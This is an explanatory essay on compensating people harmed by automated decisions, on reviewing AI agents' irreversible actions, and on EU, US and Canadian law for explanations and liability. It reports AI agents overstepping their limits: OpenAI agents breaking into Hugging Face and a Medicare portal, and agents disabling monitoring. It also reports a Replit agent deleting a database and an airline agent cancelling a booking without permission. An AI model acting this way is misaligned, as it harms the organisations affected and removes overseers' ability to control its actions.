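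The Dutch government first had to find out whom it had harmed. About 69,000 people applied for help, and it recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), from the government's website, lists what they receive. The state returns the money it wrongly collected and pays each recognised parent at least €30,000 in total. It also deals with their debts, provides free legal help and funds support from local councils. By February 2026 every recognised parent had received an assessment, but about 7,400 had objected to theirs.

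For many parents this did not cover a lost house, job or business. By March 2026, about 19,000 had claimed further damages and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for a commission that calculates each person's actual losses, and clearing that queue would have taken another 15 years. The government asked them to choose one of two faster routes, which mostly use standard amounts.

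The faster routes are also slow. Four in five claimants choose a foundation that listens to each person's story, although an online form is quicker. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that in September the foundation was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle 675. At that rate, it would handle about 4,500 claims in the 15 months to the end of 2027, instead of the roughly 10,000 needed. The government wants to finish financial repair by then, but Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that it will probably miss the date.

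The government may also have paid many people it had not wronged. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC cited seven sources close to the assessments who said that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) repeats the claim and adds that these mistakes delayed help for real victims. If the number is right, the government mistakenly paid at least €600 million, which it does not intend to reclaim.

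Poor use of records may partly explain this. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, also summarising NRC, says that for years officials assumed the tax office had stopped some parents' benefits without warning. Government auditors did not examine the office's log of outgoing letters until 2025. They judged the log accurate, and it showed that the office had repeatedly written to at least one of these families asking for evidence. Checking the log earlier might have saved money and helped the real victims sooner. But testing each claim more strictly would also have made people who had already suffered from false suspicion prove their innocence again.

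The harm spread beyond the parents who had received the benefit. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. According to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, on the opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, the mother had received €197,092 and said she had spent it all on debts. Her three children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The court considered the case exceptional, so other children will have to prove their own losses.

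Some families also had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all of these files again, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. The report describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had recently come home from a foster family. Returning money to their parents cannot restore the time the girls spent away.

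### Which actions should wait for review

Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting an agent's actions by how well somebody could reverse them. They applied five classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The examples here are invented:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
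| R0 | Changes nothing | Look up a booking | Act | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Cancel a hotel room and rebook it for a small fee | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Change who may log in | Ask every time | 39 |
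| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Send a private file to a stranger | Never act alone | 115 |

The 115 irreversible tools are 21.5% of the total, and more than half of those that change anything. But these figures come from draft labels, which the researchers wrote with help from AI. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. His rating matched the draft for only 75 of them, and he put most of the others in a more cautious class. He put just two tools in R1, although the sample contained all 31 that the draft had put there. He also made most of his ratings by approving an AI's suggestions, so they aren't an independent check.

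Many disagreements depended on circumstances that a tool's name doesn't reveal, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change. In the browser tests, whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a tab depended on the browser and the type of text box. The researchers could recover text from a plain box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and they couldn't recover text from a box that allowed formatting in any of the three.

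Following the classes strictly would also produce many requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did ordinary tasks. Their system would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such tasks a day would have to answer more than 15,000 requests, and people who receive that many tend to stop reading them.

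Reversibility is also different from seriousness, as the researchers acknowledge. Under their rules, any message deliberately sent to an outsider is irreversible, including a reply about opening hours. A better rule is to hold an action for review when

*p* × *H* × (1 − *u*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *H* is the harm if nobody corrects it, *u* is the share of that harm the organisation could still reverse or make good when it finds the error, and *c* is the cost of review, including the delay.

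Suppose one cancellation in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one does $1,000 of harm, and a review costs 50 cents. For a flight six months away, the airline can probably reverse 95% of the harm, so a review would save 0.001 × $1,000 × 0.05 = 5 cents on average, less than it costs. For a flight tomorrow, the airline may be unable to reverse any of the harm, in which case a review would save $1 on average. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so the airline should base the rule for reviews on the departure date.

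The value of *u* also depends on how long errors go unnoticed. If a bank can recall a payment only within two days of making it but checks its agent's payments once a month, it should treat most of those payments as irreversible.

Large batches of actions are worth reviewing even if each action is minor, because one misunderstanding can make them all wrong. A reviewer asked to approve 200 cancellations only needs to check whether the airline has really withdrawn the flights. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the airline hasn't, and half of the harm would be permanent, the review saves $100 on average.

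By this reasoning, an agent should wait before it sends private information outside the organisation, deletes the only copy of something, or makes a large payment that nobody can reverse. It should also wait before taking away something a person needs at a particular time, such as medical treatment, a home or the income that pays for it. The Dutch tax office could have reclaimed a disputed benefit a few months later if its suspicion had proved right, but a family that lost its house in the meantime could not simply move back in.

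Waiting can do harm too, for instance when a thief is emptying a bank account. The agent should then take the step that is easiest to reverse, such as freezing the account rather than closing it. A person should review the freeze within hours, since the customer may need the money for rent.

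## What must an organisation show when it is challenged?

If a bank's AI agent wrongly freezes a customer's account, she might ask why it happened, whether the bank had been careful, or who will pay the fee for her late rent. Different laws cover these questions, and evidence that answers one may do little to answer another.

Two people from earlier examples would fare very differently: the applicant with a low income and high debt whom a lending model scored above the bank's risk limit, and the woman who lost her seat when an airline's agent cancelled the booking she shared with her sister.

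### The European right to reasons

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which she needs to contest the decision effectively.

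The GDPR clearly covers the refused applicant, because it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. She has the same right if another company calculated the score. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

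In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU said what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because software at Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score, said that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and cited trade secrets when she asked for more. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied.

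The customer went to court again. The judges saw clear signs that the explanation was false, because the information she had received showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had led to the refusal. Their expert thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave to each fact, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

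An invented example shows how such a list could help. Suppose a customer gets 90, 90 and 30 points for three facts, and needs a score of 60. With equal weights she would pass:

(90 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 70

But suppose the third fact, her address, actually counts for 80% of the score and the other two for 10% each:

0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42

She could tell from her own points and her real score that the weights weren't equal. To work out all three weights, she would need the points and scores of three people whose points differed enough.

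The CJEU held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, the bank could tell its refused applicant that she would have qualified with ordinary debt.

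If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This overrides an Austrian rule under which trade secrets generally defeated the right to an explanation. The judges did not require companies to send every customer the expert's full list, so a customer may still depend on a regulator or court to check the explanation. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the national court has to decide the dispute itself.

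Under this ruling, an explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to understand. A counterfactual that the bank has checked by running the model is therefore safer than a list of Shapley values, but the bank can run that check only if it kept the version that made the decision. If it retrains every night and overwrites the old model, it may be unable to explain in June why it refused someone in March.

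### Decisions that a person signs

If a bank employee makes the final decision and doesn't rely heavily on the score, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, whether or not a person was involved. Anyone seriously affected by the decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

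Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. However, Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that this right matters only to people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. BEUC, a consumer federation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't specify how detailed explanations must be.

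The airline passenger has a much weaker right to reasons. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as jobs, education, policing and essential services, but not flight bookings. She could use Article 22 of the GDPR only if a court agreed that losing the seat affected her about as seriously as a refused loan would. Either way, she can ask the airline for a copy of her personal data, which might show when her booking disappeared.

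### American refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses an applicant can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, it must give the actual reasons even if she can't see how they relate to repaying a loan, but it needn't explain how or why each one counted against her.

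The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing those reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 |
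| Debt | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Credit history | 10 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debt, by 15 points, when compared with people who just passed, but on income, by 20 points, when compared with everyone. Both results are correct, so if the notice gave only one reason, the problem she tried to fix would depend on the method used. A European-style counterfactual would be more useful to her because it would show what change would have been enough for her to pass.

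In both Europe and the United States, a faithful explanation is the most useful thing a lender can offer an applicant who demands reasons. Lending her the money would solve her practical problem, but she would still have a right to know what the lender did with her data. The American rules cover only credit, so they don't help the airline passenger.

### The AI Act's rules on careful process

The AI Act also requires companies to run high-risk systems carefully, whether or not anyone complains. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. These are the duties closest to the problem of undetected failures:

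| Duty | Articles | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 12, 19 and 26 | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | Assign trained people who can override the system's output or stop it |
| Monitoring | 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |
| Incident reports | 73 | Tell the authorities about serious incidents and investigate them |

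Six months is short for an undetected failure, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its models' break-ins.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia after recording its agent's access to the Medicare portal. That is nearly twice the ordinary limit, although OpenAI was warning the affected agency, not reporting to a regulator.

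All these deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the failure. If a loan model has unlawfully discriminated against applicants for three years and nobody has noticed, no deadline has started. Only the monitoring duty requires the provider to look for such a failure, and a provider that monitors only average accuracy could miss it.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. If a model retrains automatically, the next scheduled run could overwrite the version that caused the harm. The provider would have to stop the retraining or save a copy of that version as soon as it learned of the incident.

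### Dates and exemptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules on logs and human oversight now apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

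It is harder to work out when the rules on monitoring (Article 72), incident reports (Article 73) and the right to reasons (Article 86) apply. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains them, and the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* implies that they have applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the section that defines high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. Before then, a refused applicant who relied on Article 86 might have to argue about whether any system yet counts as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not published its final guidance on incident reports, which was due in August 2025.

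The act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could keep using a loan model put on the market in early 2027 without ever having to meet these duties. It isn't clear whether retraining a model every night changes its design. If it doesn't, a system could learn to behave quite differently and remain exempt.

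The act also does not usually require an outside audit. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are currently the only listed high-risk uses that independent bodies assess. The provider of a loan model, for example, checks its own work. In the United States, OpenAI linked its new outside assessments to a promise it had made in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro.

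For high-risk systems, a full record is the best evidence that an organisation followed a careful process. If a bank accurately explained one refusal, that wouldn't show it had monitored 10,000 others, though the explanation might reveal a fault that monitoring should have caught. A prompt remedy is less important but still useful, because authorities setting a fine must consider what the company did to reduce the harm. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026. That could help applicants who each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

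The duties depend on what a system is for, not on how freely it acts. A model that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk even if nothing happens until a clerk acts on its scores. An agent is not high-risk just because it can cancel thousands of bookings or delete a company's database, as Replit's did.

### Payment whatever the process

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability it has to keep learning could affect its safety.

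Neither the applicant nor the passenger would gain much from the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses, such as those from a missed flight, don't qualify on their own. The directive wouldn't have covered Lemkin's database either, because he used it for business.

It could help a woman whose personal agent deleted her family photographs while tidying her files. She would normally have to prove that the agent was defective, that she lost something, and that the defect caused the loss. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect.

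She might still be unable to prove her case because the model is so complex. If the court finds that this makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume whichever she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut this. A good record of the agent's actions could clear the manufacturer by showing that she deleted the photographs herself from another device. If the agent did delete them, the same record would probably prove her case.

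A manufacturer takes a risk if it keeps no logs in the hope of having nothing to disclose. Missing records make the woman's case harder to prove, which helps her argue for the presumption. If the system is high-risk, failing to keep logs could also breach the AI Act, and a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

Careful testing is not in itself a defence. The manufacturer can generally avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries can limit this defence. The quickest way to reduce the claim is to restore the photographs, because under the directive losing data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the owner can get it back free, for instance from a backup.

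### Air Canada's chatbot

Customers can also sue the company that uses a system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

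The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers and that Moffatt could have checked the other page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

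Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any, because Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation established what the chatbot had told him. Paying the reduction when he first asked would have cost the airline less than losing. Air Canada might have had a defence if it could prove reasonable care, because the tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

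The passenger who lost her seat could use the same reasoning to stop an airline from blaming its agent. Her claim may be even stronger, because she had a booking, and a company that breaks a contract usually owes compensation however careful it was. The action record would show that the agent cancelled her seat without permission, but she needs another seat before the flight leaves. If the airline finds her one in time, she may have little left to claim for.

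The refused applicant would find it harder to get compensation. The GDPR provides for it when an infringement causes damage, but she would have to show what that damage was. If the refusal was otherwise sound but the bank withheld its reasons, she may get only a truthful explanation.

### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can sue on behalf of people who don't yet know whether an agent harmed them. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has ruled on his allegations.

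According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI's development and testing were a public nuisance, meaning that they threatened a considerable number of people and that the possible harm outweighed their social value. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable".

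OpenAI's spokesman said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

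80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant. The state may count violations differently, and it also wants orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These could cost the company far more.

The records from June are more relevant to whether OpenAI tested the agents responsibly than an explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which would not settle the question. The records show that staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI could cite the investigation as evidence of care, while the state could cite the decision to continue as evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning. OpenAI's notices to affected organisations might persuade a judge that fewer orders are needed, but they have no bearing on whether its earlier statements about safety were true.

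The same records could matter less under a different legal claim. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit, which concerns ChatGPT rather than the break-in, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Evidence of careful testing can defeat a negligence claim but generally not a strict liability claim, though it may still help to show that a product wasn't defective.

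### When records become paperwork

If a company expects its records to end up in court, its staff may write them for lawyers. They might leave out doubts, or list every imaginable risk without changing the system. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting satisfied the City of Vienna, though a court later saw clear signs that the explanation was false. An official who read only that statement could not have found the problem.

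Honest records can also hurt the company that keeps them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and its research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Publishing less wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI, because the complaint also accuses it of a lack of transparency.

The law can discourage concealment, as the presumption of defect does. EU law also allows fines for companies that give the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but these fines help only if someone finds out that the information is wrong. The Omnibus replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2027. That lets a company write a plan that suits its system, but it may make a poor plan harder to spot.

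A company can test whether its records are useful by using them. Each month, a bank could pick 20 refusals at random and ask someone outside the lending team to reproduce each score from the stored data and model, then check the reasons given to the applicant. If all 20 pass, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of that month's refusals would fail. The airline could send itself a complaint like the stranded passenger's and time how long it takes someone to find a seat.
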